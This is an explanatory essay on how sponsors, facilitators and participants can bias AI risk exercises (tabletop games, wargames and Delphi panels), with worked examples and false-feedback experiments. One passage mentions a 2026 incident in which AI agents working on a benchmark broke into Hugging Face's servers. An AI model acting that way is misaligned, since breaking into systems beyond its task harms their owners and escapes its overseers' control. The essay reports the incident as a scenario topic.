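# How participants, sponsors and facilitators shape the results of AI risk exercises

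## What AI risk exercises are and who takes part in them

AI risk exercises are organised sessions in which people work out how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and what governments, companies or others might do about it. Organisers use them because most of these harms have not happened yet, so there is little data and they rely largely on people's judgement. Some exercises look like board games, with teams, turns and dice. Some are questionnaires that experts answer several times. In others, a group tries to break a plan or a computer system before a real enemy can. The people who pay for, run and take part in these exercises usually already have opinions about AI, and often a stake in the outcome. Both can change the results, even when nobody means to deceive.

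In the game Intelligence Rising, teams playing governments and technology companies race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), a review of 43 sessions, mentions that the designers added a rule for modelling computing resources because a participant asked for one. It was probably a good request, since teams fought over computing power in most sessions, but it made one player's view of what matters in AI part of a game that other people went on to play. The timing of such requests matters to the wargame researcher Downes-Martin (2014), who argues in *The Three Witches of War Gaming* that a game's director can use senior players' good ideas while the design is still open but should resist those players if they try to redesign the game during play.

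### How the exercises run

A sponsor, which can be a person or an organisation, commissions each exercise and usually pays for it. In a tabletop exercise, the simplest kind, a designer turns the sponsor's worry (a chatbot leaking customer data, say) into a scenario, and a facilitator takes a group through it in a few hours. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which everyone gets the same prompts and small teams work out their own responses under time pressure. The written product is often just a list of gaps and things to fix. The Australian Government's *Test your scenario* is a free tabletop kit for any organisation that uses AI, and participants don't need technical knowledge. A team downloads the guide and slides, picks a scenario close to its own use of AI, talks it through and writes down what to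 do next.

A wargame adds opponents and consequences. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* divides the process into design, development, execution, and analysis with a report. The sponsor brings a problem and agrees with the wargame director, who runs the whole project, on an aim, no more than three or four objectives, and how the sponsor will use the results. Designers draft the game and test it with trial players. During the game, players make decisions, adjudicators determine the results, and players must deal with those results in their next turn. In larger games, a separate group called the white cell adjudicates and controls play. Analysts sit with the teams and record what the players decide and why, and their notes become the report.

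The two formats overlap in practice, and the term "scenario exercise" covers both. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call Intelligence Rising a tabletop exercise, though its teams compete and a facilitator resolves their moves, partly by rolling dice.

A red team attacks something that already exists. In the military version, a team plays the enemy, studies a plan or a piece of equipment and works out how to defeat it, as the naval officer and gaming expert Robert Rubel describes in an essay appended to *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004). AI developers use the term for people who try to make a model misbehave. In both cases, the organisation that owns the target usually decides what the team may attack, how much access it gets and how long it has. The team reports which attacks worked, and the owner decides what to fix and what to publish. A red cell, by contrast, is the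 opposing side in a wargame. Its members are players, and the director often restricts what they can do so that the game meets its objectives.

A Delphi study, a method that RAND researchers devised in the late 1940s and early 1950s, does not require a meeting. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The researchers who run the study, called conveners, choose a group of experts, called panellists, and send them a questionnaire. Each panellist answers anonymously and gives reasons. In the next round, the panellists see how their answers compare with everyone else's and either confirm or revise them. The rounds stop when the answers stabilise, the panel agrees, or the conveners reach a preset number of rounds. The conveners then summarise the result, often as a set of consensus statements.

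*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a large recent exercise that took 272 experts through three rounds on 24 kinds of AI risk. The sponsor, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, reviewed the design but, by the researchers' account, had no influence on the collection, analysis or reporting of the data.

Participants vary a good deal. Groups that arranged their own sessions of Intelligence Rising included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses, and five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk already. Company leaders now hold their own exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI executives were planning for the aftermath of a major AI incident, and *OpenAI Wargaming Response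 in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) compared the sessions to the Pentagon's war games. The same company can sponsor such an exercise, supply its players and be its subject.

### Six places where a preference can enter

In every format, someone has to decide what question to ask, what scenario to use, who takes part, how to adjudicate or give feedback, how to combine the answers and what to write in the report. Their preferences can influence any of these six decisions.

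The wording of the question limits the answers. According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, broad questions tend to produce topics for further study, while narrow ones tend to produce specific hypotheses. If an AI company asks a room of managers how to win back public trust after an accident, they will talk about communication and compensation and have little reason to ask whether the company should have released the system.

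A scenario's design can steer participants toward a conclusion. Intelligence Rising's designers made AI advance faster in the game than their own median estimates because they wanted players to leave thinking that progress might be quicker than they had expected. This choice pushed players toward alarm, but the designers later found, to their chagrin, that the game's pace was closer to what happened than the pace they had thought likely.

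Choosing the people involved is perhaps the easiest way to influence an exercise's results without noticing. Rubel describes sponsors who decide everything important before the game and then hand-pick the participants, including the moderators.

An adjudicator's opinions can shape the outcome of an exercise. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) includes an exercise about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The adjudicator gives each move a difficulty and a modifier, and the move succeeds if the roll of a twenty-sided die plus the modifier reaches the difficulty. With no modifier, a difficulty of 11 means a 50% chance of success and a difficulty of 15 means 30%. An adjudicator who thinks regulators are ineffectual can therefore lower the regulator's chance of success by twenty percentage points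 by raising the difficulty from 11 to 15. The adjudicator may be right, but the players will experience that opinion as something that happened. In a Delphi study, conveners can have a similar influence through the feedback they give between rounds. If they circulate the average answer but leave out the dissenters' reasons, they give dissenters an answer to move toward without giving anyone else a reason to move away from it.

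The method used to combine estimates matters most when a few people disagree sharply with the rest. If five panellists put the chance of a disaster at 1, 1, 2, 3 and 43%, the mean is 10% and the median is 2%. Both are fair summaries, so someone who prefers one can justify reporting it. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if developers and governments carry on as they are. Those figures are panel means, and they warn that small changes to the definitions on their harm scale could push individual risks across the 10% line.

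Finally, someone writes the report on the exercise. Rubel complains that some organisations hold a discussion, call it a wargame and then write that "the game demonstrated" something, when the game contained no events that could demonstrate anything.

### Training, analysis and persuasion

Organisers run exercises mainly for training, analysis or persuasion, and whether a design is sound depends on its purpose. Training gives players practice in making decisions. Analysis gives the sponsor information from watching players decide. Persuasion moves an audience toward a view or a course of action. NATO Allied Command Transformation makes a similar distinction between "learning" wargames, which are for training, and "analytic" ones, and adds that most games contain some of both.

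The sped-up AI progress in Intelligence Rising is reasonable for training, which, like a fire drill, need not assume an average day. It would be a poor choice for analysis that treated the number of sessions ending in disaster as a forecast, because the designers chose the fast pace. Conversely, a Delphi convener keeps panellists apart and anonymous so that rank and personality carry less weight, which is sensible for collecting estimates but useless for preparing a crisis team that will have to argue face to face.

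Some sponsors use exercises to persuade, but they seldom announce it. Weuve and colleagues advise designers to look out for objectives that a sponsor has but cannot state for political reasons. Rubel considers it legitimate to use games to spread a new concept through an organisation, provided the sponsor conducts them fairly. Some organisations openly combine purposes. On the US Army War College's podcast War Room, a host asked a member of the Gaming Lab at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, how its games served a research agenda "designed to shape the choices of leaders". The guest named analysis as the first use.

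An exercise designed to persuade can succeed completely and still be worthless as evidence. Weuve and colleagues define a healthy game as one that meets its objectives, a definition they admit is narrow. By that definition, a game that a sponsor stages to win support for a doctrine is healthy if it wins that support, whatever the players learned about the doctrine. This becomes a problem when someone later cites the game as a test of the doctrine.

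### What makes a conclusion comfortable

A comfortable conclusion is a result closer to what the sponsor, facilitator or participants wanted than it would have been without their influence.

A comfortable conclusion is one that fits somebody's wishes, even if those wishes are gloomy. Suppose a panel left to itself would put the chance of some AI catastrophe at 12%. If a developer hoping for 4% sponsored the panel and it reported 8%, that would be a comfortable conclusion. If the sponsor were instead a campaign group hoping for 30% and the panel reported 20%, that would also be a comfortable conclusion, although it would frighten readers.

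A result that pleases the sponsor isn't necessarily a product of influence, since the exercise might have given the same answer without it. Results can also be distorted without anyone wanting a particular answer. Rubel recalls a student wargame in which a computer model rated friendly aircraft at only 25% effectiveness at night, because programmers had written that part of the code before night-vision equipment was introduced. The rating was wrong, and the players were furious.

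R₀, the result an exercise would have produced without the influence of those involved, is hard to establish because that exercise never takes place. Running the exercise again doesn't reveal R₀, because no two wargames will ever be exactly alike, as NATO Allied Command Transformation concedes. If a second game with a different sponsor ends differently, the cause may be the sponsor, the new players or a die roll. W, the result someone wants, can also be hard to find when the sponsor has reasons to keep it quiet. It is not obvious what "without their influence" should mean for participants, since they are invited for their expertise. The sensible comparison keeps the participants' knowledge and the evidence the same and changes only what people hope for.

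That comparison also separates bias from learning. Panellists in a Delphi study are supposed to change their answers, and Saeri and colleagues count it as a benefit that experts who misread a definition in one round can correct themselves in the next. A panellist who drops from 30% to 10% after reading a good argument that an existing safeguard would stop the disaster has learned something. Another panellist might make the same change because 10% is the group's answer and he doesn't want to stand out, and the two revisions would look identical in the spreadsheet. His change may still be reasonable, since the opinion of a few dozen well-informed colleagues is itself some evidence. Evidence that he moves more readily when the group's answer is the one he, or the sponsor, hoped for would suggest bias.

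Because R₀ cannot be observed, each kind of evidence provides different, indirect information about it. Researchers can use theory to identify who has a motive to skew a result and in which direction, though a motive does not prove that anyone acted on it. Experiments come closest to supplying the missing comparison. Researchers can randomly assign people to groups that differ only in the feedback they see or the facilitator they get, then attribute the difference in results to that feedback or facilitator. However, these experiments usually involve short tasks with little at stake for participants.

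Case records come from real exercises with careers and budgets at stake, and a good one can show exactly who changed what. They survive mostly because somebody objected, so they are a poor guide to how often such changes happen. Observed exercises, where someone takes notes on ordinary sessions, also capture the uneventful ones, if the note-taking is reliable. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising filled in their record form for 17 of the 43 sessions, and the people recording the game had also designed it. Surveys can ask hundreds of participants whether they felt pressure or held something back. They can show how common these experiences are, but a panellist who drifted toward the group's view without noticing will report that nothing happened.

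## Why participants and sponsors would bend a result: the theory

Four mechanisms can bias an exercise's result toward what someone wants, even if nobody lies. The participants may not be representative of the people who could have taken part. They may influence one another or judge in their own interest, and the facilitator may have reasons to prefer one outcome. Most exercises probably involve all four to some degree.

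### Selection

An organiser decides whom to invite, the invitees decide whether to come, and those who come decide whether to stay. Any of these decisions can skew the group's makeup.

Organisers invite people they have heard of, who mostly work on the same problems and think them important. Andersen, Hansen and Selin (2021), in *Stakeholder inclusion in scenario planning*, reviewed 30 European projects that brought outsiders into scenario planning, which involves writing several contrasting stories about the future and testing plans against them. In all but two, researchers or experts started the project and chose the participants. Critics of participation have long complained that the results typically reflect the interests of whoever started the process, and Poskitt's doctoral thesis on participatory scenario planning begins from that complaint.

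A balanced invitation list doesn't guarantee a balanced panel. One project in the review by Andersen and colleagues invited 754 experts to a Delphi study, and 80 took part. Suppose half of those invited had thought some risk was 20% and the other half had thought it was 2%, an average of 11%. If 15% of the worried experts and 6% of the unworried ones had accepted, about 80 people would have taken part, but their average would have been nearly 15%. With the acceptance rates swapped, the average would have been about 7% with the same turnout, so a reader couldn't tell from the turnout which had happened.

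Panellists also decide whether to stay in the exercise. A panellist whose answer is far from the rest has to defend it in every round and sees each time that hardly anyone agrees. If he drops out, the group's average moves although nobody has changed their mind. But people with extreme views sometimes care most about the subject and stay longer than everyone else, so theory alone doesn't settle which kind of person leaves.

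### Social influence

People move toward a group's view because they want to fit in, which psychologists call normative influence, or because they think the group knows something they don't, which is informational influence. Anonymity in a Delphi study weakens normative influence. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed the social psychology and concluded that some of both kinds of influence remains. An anonymous panellist can still see that no one else agrees with him. He may also take another panellist's confidence as a sign of status, though confidence is a poor guide to expertise.

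*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) splits the change in a group's opinion into a pull toward its accurate members and a competing pull toward its average, which it calls herding. In *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks*, Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022) prove a related result for a model in which people repeatedly revise their estimates to a weighted average of one another's. Influence improves the group's estimate if the more accurate members carry relatively more weight, and worsens it if they carry less. Ideally, the accurate members are both well connected and resistant to influence.

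For a question like the chance of an AI catastrophe, nobody knows who the accurate people are, so people give weight to whoever seems to deserve it. According to *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), when groups talk freely, the most dogmatic or dominant member tends to sway the others, some members tend to play political games, and people tend to discuss what they all know already and keep back what only they know. Bolger and Wright point out that people who receive advice usually change their opinion less than they should, and that a Delphi study gains accuracy only if the panellists further from the truth move more than those closer to it.

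### Motivated judgement

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, call a judgement motivationally biased when the desirability or undesirability of an event, outcome or choice influences it. Some cases are deliberate, as when a contractor underestimates costs to win a bid. People can also do this without meaning to, as when they underestimate how long a software project will take even though nobody is pressing them and they gain nothing by it.

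The bias can enter before anyone has a number in mind. An expert asked for a probability gathers considerations, weighs them and then settles on a figure. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe a motivational bias in which people search selectively, without noticing, for evidence that confirms what they believe. An engineer who hopes that her company's safeguard works may easily recall the tests it passed and ask harder questions about the ones it failed, so that her final figure honestly summarizes one-sided evidence.

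Bias can run toward pessimism as well as optimism, which is the more obvious guess. Alongside wishful thinking, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list a bias that comes from wanting to be prudent about harm. Their account of it is a little muddled. They write that people assign lower probabilities to undesirable events, but they also describe risk assessors who deliberately choose "conservative" assumptions, which would overstate the danger. Both surely happen. An expert who has spent a career warning about AI, or who dreads being the one who missed the danger, has reasons to want a high figure.

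The theory makes the practical effect sound more certain than it is. A sponsor's critics would worry most about experts bending estimates to favour an option they already prefer, but Montibeller and von Winterfeldt found only anecdotal evidence of this, such as a risk assessment by Defra, the British environment ministry. They also consider every motivational bias hard to correct. An analyst can talk someone out of an error in probability by showing them the logic, but no such demonstration can correct an estimate shaped by what someone hopes is true.

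Interests may also make people more willing to follow the group, as the experimental paper *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* found. If that holds for expert panels, the effects of motive and social influence would add to each other.

### The facilitator's incentives

Facilitators seldom find out whether an exercise's conclusions were right. Nobody can check the conclusions of a workshop about AI accidents in 2035 until then, and the client decides whether to rehire the facilitator long before that. Feedback forms arrive immediately, and they record whether participants enjoyed the day and felt that the facilitator listened to them. A facilitator who wants good feedback and another contract therefore has reason to drop a scenario that annoyed a senior participant, steer a divided group toward a conclusion everyone can accept, and soften the report.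 This may not feel like cheating, because agreement among participants also looks like the sign of a well-run session.

Facilitators face little scrutiny in the published literature. According to *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention*, the literature on scenario planning is full of apparent success stories but has surprisingly few rigorous evaluations. A consultant can therefore build a good reputation on satisfied clients alone. Sponsors can also apply pressure openly, as stakeholders do when they interfere with the game in Downes-Martin's account of wargaming.

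Some facilitators care more about a cause than about the next contract, and they may push against the sponsor's wishes. The designers of Intelligence Rising, who deliberately sped up AI development in the exercise, were in this position. Such facilitators may well be right about the cause, but their design partly produces the participants' alarm, so that alarm isn't independent evidence for the cause.

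### Five panellists

Suppose five panellists put the chance of some AI catastrophe at 1, 2, 5, 20 and 40%. The mean is 13.6% and the median is 5%. The facilitator reports the median, and every panellist moves halfway toward it, so the highest estimate falls to 22.5% and the lowest rises to 3%. The mean falls to 9.3%. Then the highest panellist drops out, tired of disagreeing with the group, and the mean of the remaining four is 6%. The panel's mean has fallen by more than half without anyone learning anything new about AI.

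Now suppose the facilitator misreports the median. The table gives the second round for all five panellists.

| Median the facilitator reports | Estimates afterwards (%) | Mean (%) | Gap between lowest and highest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first round) | 1, 2, 5, 20, 40 | 13.6 | 39 |
| 2 (false) | 1.5, 2, 3.5, 11, 21 | 7.8 | 19.5 |
| 5 (true) | 3, 3.5, 5, 12.5, 22.5 | 9.3 | 19.5 |
| 20 (false) | 10.5, 11, 12.5, 20, 30 | 16.8 | 19.5 |

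If everyone moves a fraction *w* of the way toward a reported figure *f*, and the old mean is *m*, the new mean is (1 − *w*)*m* + *wf*. Here *w* is one half, so the mean moves halfway toward the reported figure, whether or not that figure is true. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates also shrinks by half in every case. A sponsor who took this narrowing as a sign that the experts were getting closer to the right answer would be equally reassured by the true report and by either false one.

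Most of the fall in the mean can happen with an honest facilitator. Reporting the true median lowers the mean by 4.3 points, and lying about the median lowers it by only another 1.5. Reporting the true mean would have left the mean at 13.6%, because the average doesn't change when everyone moves halfway toward it. So the choice between two accurate summaries affects the result more here than the lie does.

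Median feedback pulls the mean down in this example because a few high estimates put the mean above the median, as often happens when most people think a disaster unlikely. When most panellists think the event likely, the same honest procedure pushes the mean up. Estimates of 60, 80, 95, 98 and 99% have a mean of 86.4% and a median of 95%, and after everyone moves halfway to the median the mean is 90.7%. Departures can also raise or lower the mean. If the lowest of the original five panellists had left after the honest round, the mean would have risen from 9.3% to 10.9%.

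Real panellists won't all move halfway. If each moved only a quarter of the way to the true median, the mean would be about 11.5%. If the panellist at 40 refused to move while the rest went halfway, it would be 12.8%. In a face-to-face discussion there may be no reported figure, just one person the others listen to. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) models that case by giving one member extra weight and dividing the rest equally among all members. If the leader gets an extra third, the five panellists arrive at 22.4% when the most worried leads and 9.4% when the least worried does.

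Whether any of these shifts is an improvement depends on the real chance. The honest round brought the mean closer to the truth if that chance is 5%, but took it further away if it is 20%. Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that when a few first estimates lay far above the rest, groups tended to do better after some members gained more influence than others. When the estimates were more evenly spread around the middle, equal influence worked better. They explain that a few wild guesses can distort a plain average, and that giving extra weight to a randomly chosen person tends to dilute those guesses. That is encouraging for panels with lopsided estimates, but the tasks in those experiments had answers that someone could check. For a catastrophe that hasn't happened, nobody can check whether a panellist who says 40% is guessing wildly or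 is the only one who has understood the problem.

### The case for co-creation and buy-in

The mechanisms described so far are a strong argument for keeping sponsors and participants out of exercise design. But people who run exercises professionally often recommend involving them, and their best-known example is the oil company Shell.

From 1971 to 1981, Pierre Wack ran the part of Shell's planning group that studied the business environment. According to *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), the planners could see by the early 1970s that oil was about to turn from a buyers' market into a sellers' market. Demand for Middle Eastern oil was rising fast, and the countries with the largest reserves had little use for more revenue. But Shell's managers kept exploring, building refineries and ordering tankers.

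In September 1972 Shell's planners presented two families of scenarios to top management. The A family included a disruption of the oil supply. The B family assumed there would be enough oil, and the planners wrote it to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as usual. One B scenario, which they called "three miracles", required huge finds in every oil province at once, producer countries willing to drain their reserves for the benefit of consumers, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. Top management was impressed and adopted scenario planning in the central offices and larger operating companies. The next tier of managers sat through long and apparently appreciative meetings, but some months later the planners found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios.

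Wack thought that managers make decisions using a mental picture of their business, and that information which doesn't connect with this picture has no effect on them. He wanted each set of scenarios to include a "surprise-free" one that matched what most managers already expected, even though such futures rarely arrive, because managers who find every scenario alien feel threatened and reject the whole exercise. For 1973 the planners tied the same oil shock to each group's worries. They told the exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and the refiners that theirs was becoming a low-growth industry. When the embargo came that October, the company had a shared vocabulary to describe it.

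An accurate warning that nobody acts on prevents no accidents, so an organisation can gain more from a slightly worse analysis that its managers use. An unwelcome scenario may even do harm. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, by Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, describes a failed exercise at a company it calls Beta Co. Nine senior managers interviewed beforehand thought the strategy was failing and saw no good alternative. One expected the firm to be gone within ten years if it kept that strategy, while another thought complete change was twenty years off. Wright and colleagues interpret the managers' long timetables, their habit of leaving the decision to the board and their praise for the old product as ways of coping with stress. Frightening scenarios that offer no way out set off the same defences and entrench the old strategy. But some of the managers may have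 believed that change would be slow, and in an interview honest belief is hard to tell from avoidance.

Participants also know things that designers don't, as the request for a computing rule in Intelligence Rising showed. The "three miracles" persuaded people at Shell because the company's own exploration staff supplied the odds, about 30% for each oil province. If three provinces were independent, the chance of success in all three would be under 3%. Researchers on a project in the Swiss mountains, one of those that Andersen and colleagues reviewed, credited local people with broadening their view and keeping them on problems that mattered in the region. The researchers had trouble getting politicians to use the results, and concluded that they should have involved politicians from the start. *Participatory scenario planning in place-based social-ecological research*, a summary by the research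 network PECS, reports that 23 such cases produced a dialogue between different kinds of knowledge.

### Acceptance is not likelihood

People's willingness to accept a scenario doesn't show that it is likely. Shell's managers in 1972 would gladly have accepted a future in which the world muddled through. Shell's planners wrote them one, though Wack admits that the planners couldn't rationally justify it.

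Shell's later history suggests that winning leaders' buy-in can make scenarios less farsighted. According to *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025), the company ignored its first scenarios because a small group in London had written them without involving enough top leaders. Senior leaders had more ownership of the later ones, which had far more impact but were "perhaps less brilliant or farsighted". A strategy+business article on Wack's legacy adds that scenarios didn't prevent some very costly investments by Shell in the 1970s and 1980s, or the 1995 row over its plan to sink the Brent Spar oil storage platform.

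Wack's account is also weaker evidence for buy-in than its reputation implies. He was describing his own department's work, and he concedes that the events of October 1973 convinced any managers whom the scenarios had not. The embargo may have caused much of the change he credits to the redesign. Even a well-designed exercise can fail if the person at the top wants something else. O’Keefe and Wright, in *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions*, describe a company where the chief executive's aspirations prevailed despite strong, organised pressure to rethink a fragile strategy.

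Research on participatory scenario planning has found the problem among participants too. Andersen and colleagues cite work in which local people, who couldn't know about every outside influence, wrote storylines that conflicted with the science. Reinhardt, Liersch and colleagues (2018) evaluated four African projects in *Systematic evaluation of scenario assessments supporting sustainable integrated natural resources management*. In one project, participants who had lived through a revolution and a long, unstable transition were understandably reluctant to write unpleasant scenarios, so the finished set left out futures that may have been quite likely.

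In one European land-use project, the sponsor, the European Environment Agency, gave stakeholders full responsibility for the scenarios. The stakeholders felt strong ownership, and the power to write the storylines made them more aware of the need to agree. That is a good outcome for people who have to manage a landscape together, but the same arrangement in a panel estimating a probability would deliberately introduce the social influence described earlier.

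Direct tests are scarce. The best is Healey and Hodgkinson's *Overcoming strategic persistence*, an experiment using a business simulation in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Players who first imagined several different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning one. The effect was weaker among those who had done well with the old strategy, much as Wack would have expected. Because the game had a winning strategy, the experiment shows that imagining several futures can move people toward a right answer, not just a different one. It doesn't compare players who wrote their own scenarios with players who received someone else's, so it doesn't test co-creation. The participatory projects tend to report ownership, learning and use, which are evidence that co-creation gets results accepted, but it is almost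 untested whether co-creation makes them more accurate.

It seems sensible to give participants the most say over what they know, such as how their organisation works and what would worry it, and much less over how likely an unwelcome event is. Wack's planners did something close to this in 1973. They gave managers two "phantom" scenarios, in which the shock came five or fifteen years late, so that managers could work out how much they would regret preparing too early. The planners themselves regarded both scenarios as illusions.

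### What to expect if the theory is right

If social influence works as described, panellists will move toward whatever figure they see, and their answers will converge even when that figure is false. Agreement at the end of a Delphi study would then be poor evidence of accuracy. Experimenters can test for this influence by giving panellists false feedback. Showing panellists their true median should lower the mean estimate of risks that most of them think unlikely and raise it for risks that most think likely, whatever the sponsor wants.

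If motivated judgement shapes the results, experts with similar knowledge but opposite interests should give different answers, and the gap should be widest on questions that nobody can check soon. Estimates of risk should also be higher when the sponsor hopes for alarm than when it hopes for calm. If estimates move toward the middle of the first-round estimates no matter who is paying, herding is the better explanation.

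If selection affects the results, the people who decline or drop out should hold different opinions from those who stay. If their opinions are similar, a low response rate does little damage to the average. The theory also predicts that facilitators will have the most influence where the rules leave the most to their judgement, and that they will favour the result the client wants if they need repeat work, or the result that helps their cause if they have one.

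People should be more willing to use co-created exercises. If participants mainly contribute knowledge, the results should also be more accurate than an expert team's, and outsiders with no stake should find them more convincing. If participants mainly contribute preferences, the results will be popular with the people who wrote them but no better at predicting what happens.

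## Experiments on Delphi panels

The conveners of a Delphi study control everything that panellists learn about one another, so they can easily test whether panellists will move toward any figure they see, even a false one. This is a severe test of the method, because RAND designed it to free experts from social pressure. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) argues that ordinary committees press members to conform and let the biggest talkers sway everyone else. He cites the psychologist Solomon Asch, who had shown how strong the pressure to conform is by surrounding a volunteer with accomplices who all gave an obviously wrong answer.

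In 1953 Dalkey and his RAND colleague Olaf Helmer added the method's defining feature, repeated rounds with feedback in between. No panellist would have to give in to the group, because the result was the median of their final answers. Dalkey guessed that by 1969 well over a hundred Delphi studies were finished, under way or planned, so finding out whether the method worked had become fairly urgent.

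### RAND's own tests

In 1968 Dalkey's team paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but could make informed guesses, which the researchers could check. Between rounds the students saw the group's median and its quartiles, the figures that mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.

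First-round answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. In the second round they drew closer together, and the group's median became more accurate in 89 cases, less accurate in 51 and stayed the same in 80. Chance would rarely produce such an uneven split, though Dalkey acknowledged that the average improvement was small. Reconsidering the questions doesn't seem to explain the improvement by itself. When two groups answered again without feedback, one improved on nine questions and got worse on nine, and the other improved on four and got worse on seven.

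Delphi groups also did better than discussion groups, but the difference was less clear. In one comparison, the Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion groups on 7, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Dalkey also cites an experiment by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them, and groups free to use any method were more accurate on 2.

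If every student had moved to the median, it would have stayed where it was. Dalkey's explanation for why feedback improved the median is that the students who kept their first answers, whom he calls holdouts, had been more accurate to begin with than those who changed. Suppose half of a group holds out with an average answer of 10 and the other half averages 30, so the whole group averages 20. If the second half moves halfway to 20, its average falls to 25 and the group's to 17.5. The group has moved toward the holdouts, which is an improvement if they are nearer the truth.

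If the holdouts are merely stubborn, the same arithmetic moves the group away from the right answer. A student who won't change an answer to an almanac question may well remember something relevant. But when panellists estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, a holdout may know something or may have spent ten years defending that number in public. Dalkey's data can't show how often each is the case, because his students had no reputations at stake when they answered questions about telephones in Africa.

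Dalkey also found that how far students moved their answers depended on how far they had been from the median and from the true answer, but much more on the distance from the median. He concluded that the answers had converged too much. In the first round, a group's average error grew roughly in proportion to the spread of its answers, so close agreement was a fair sign of accuracy. After feedback, the error was larger for a given spread, so a reader who sees only the narrow final range of a Delphi study will tend to trust it too much.

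Dalkey proposed telling each panellist only where his own answer ranked in the group, and not the median, so that he would have no target. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) tested this on 20 general-knowledge questions in *The Delphi Method, IV* and found no improvement over the usual statistics. When they instead added a relevant fact to the median and quartiles, panellists changed more answers and their accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount. Panellists can evidently make good use of relevant facts, so a convener who sends out only statistics is likely to get less accurate answers than the method allows.

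### False feedback

In an experiment published in 1977, two groups of thirty US Air Force officers studying for a master's degree in business took part in a Delphi on thirty factual statements. The experimenter gave one group false statistics on fifteen of the statements and the other group false statistics on the remaining fifteen, so each group served as the control for the other.

The experimenter largely succeeded in steering the officers to the answers he had chosen, and additional rounds strengthened the effect. A similar experiment with questions about values also worked. The false figures also affected how far the answers converged and how soon they settled, so a convener who stops when answers stop changing, as many do, can't rely on stability to reveal a mistake.

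Expertise gave panellists little protection against false feedback in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique* (Tolon, 2005). The panellists had mathematical training and estimated the areas of irregular shapes, a task well within their abilities. Most still moved toward a false group answer, and again the effect grew with more rounds. Their confidence mostly rose over the rounds, whereas the confidence of the misled officers fell. Asking panellists how sure they are is therefore a poor way to find out whether they have been misled. Dalkey also found that confidence ratings didn't let him pick out a more accurate subgroup of students.

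Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in a chapter of *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications*, asked 21 people to rate nine goals for an imaginary transport project on a nine-point scale. One goal was to keep building and running costs low. After the first round, the researchers replaced the real ratings for that goal with false ones that had a very different average. They picked it because participants had largely agreed on it and would be surprised by the change.

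In the second round a number of participants lowered their ratings toward the false average. They then saw the true second-round ratings, and most of the shift disappeared in the third round. Scheibe and colleagues suggest that people had compromised between their own view and what they thought was the group's, then moved back when they learned the group was closer to them than they had thought. The average ended at 5.86, down from 6.14 in the first round, and the researchers treat the difference as a lasting effect of the false feedback. That seems doubtful, because the average for another goal, preserving the recreational and social environment, rose from 6.57 to 7.47 over the same rounds with accurate feedback throughout. Without a comparison group, the drop of 0.28 could be ordinary drift.

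The officers' answers, by contrast, moved further with each extra round. Together, the two experiments suggest that the effect of a single mistake by a convener may fade, while that of a steady bias may grow. But the experiments differed in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

Scheibe and colleagues also surveyed their participants afterwards. Those whose final ratings were closest to the most popular ones were less satisfied with the process and found it harder to exchange ideas through the feedback. Conforming may have made them unhappy, or people who disliked the exercise may have given up and picked the popular answer. The researchers worried that anonymity may make it easier for people to give in on paper without changing their minds. A sponsor who bases a policy on such a consensus may find that the policy has fewer supporters than the report implied.

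None of this proves that the panellists were irrational, since a group's answer is some evidence and the officers had no reason to suspect that the one they were given was false. Even Tolon's mathematicians could have reasoned that an average of several estimates is usually more accurate than a single estimate. False-feedback experiments measure how much the reported figure shifts panellists' answers, but they don't show whether panellists learned from it or wanted to fit in.

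A median that the convener reports accurately can mislead in much the same way as an invented one if worried experts accepted the invitation more often than unworried ones. The few unworried panellists see a median higher than the field's and, if they behave like the people in these experiments, move toward it. The panel then appears to agree on a figure that reflects who accepted the invitation.

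### Sackman's critique and the record on accuracy

The harshest criticism of Delphi came from inside RAND. In *Delphi Critique*, Sackman (1975) reviewed about 150 Delphi studies and concluded that the method failed to meet professional standards for psychological tests and questionnaires. He found that conveners had no consistent procedure for choosing experts, asked vague questions and accepted snap judgements on complicated matters. He called the reported consensus "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus", and urged companies and governments to drop the conventional form of the method until someone had validated it.

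According to *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978), Helmer called this a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception, but he accepted that many other criticisms of Delphi were justified. OBrien concluded that the method's validity was still not established after 25 years of use.
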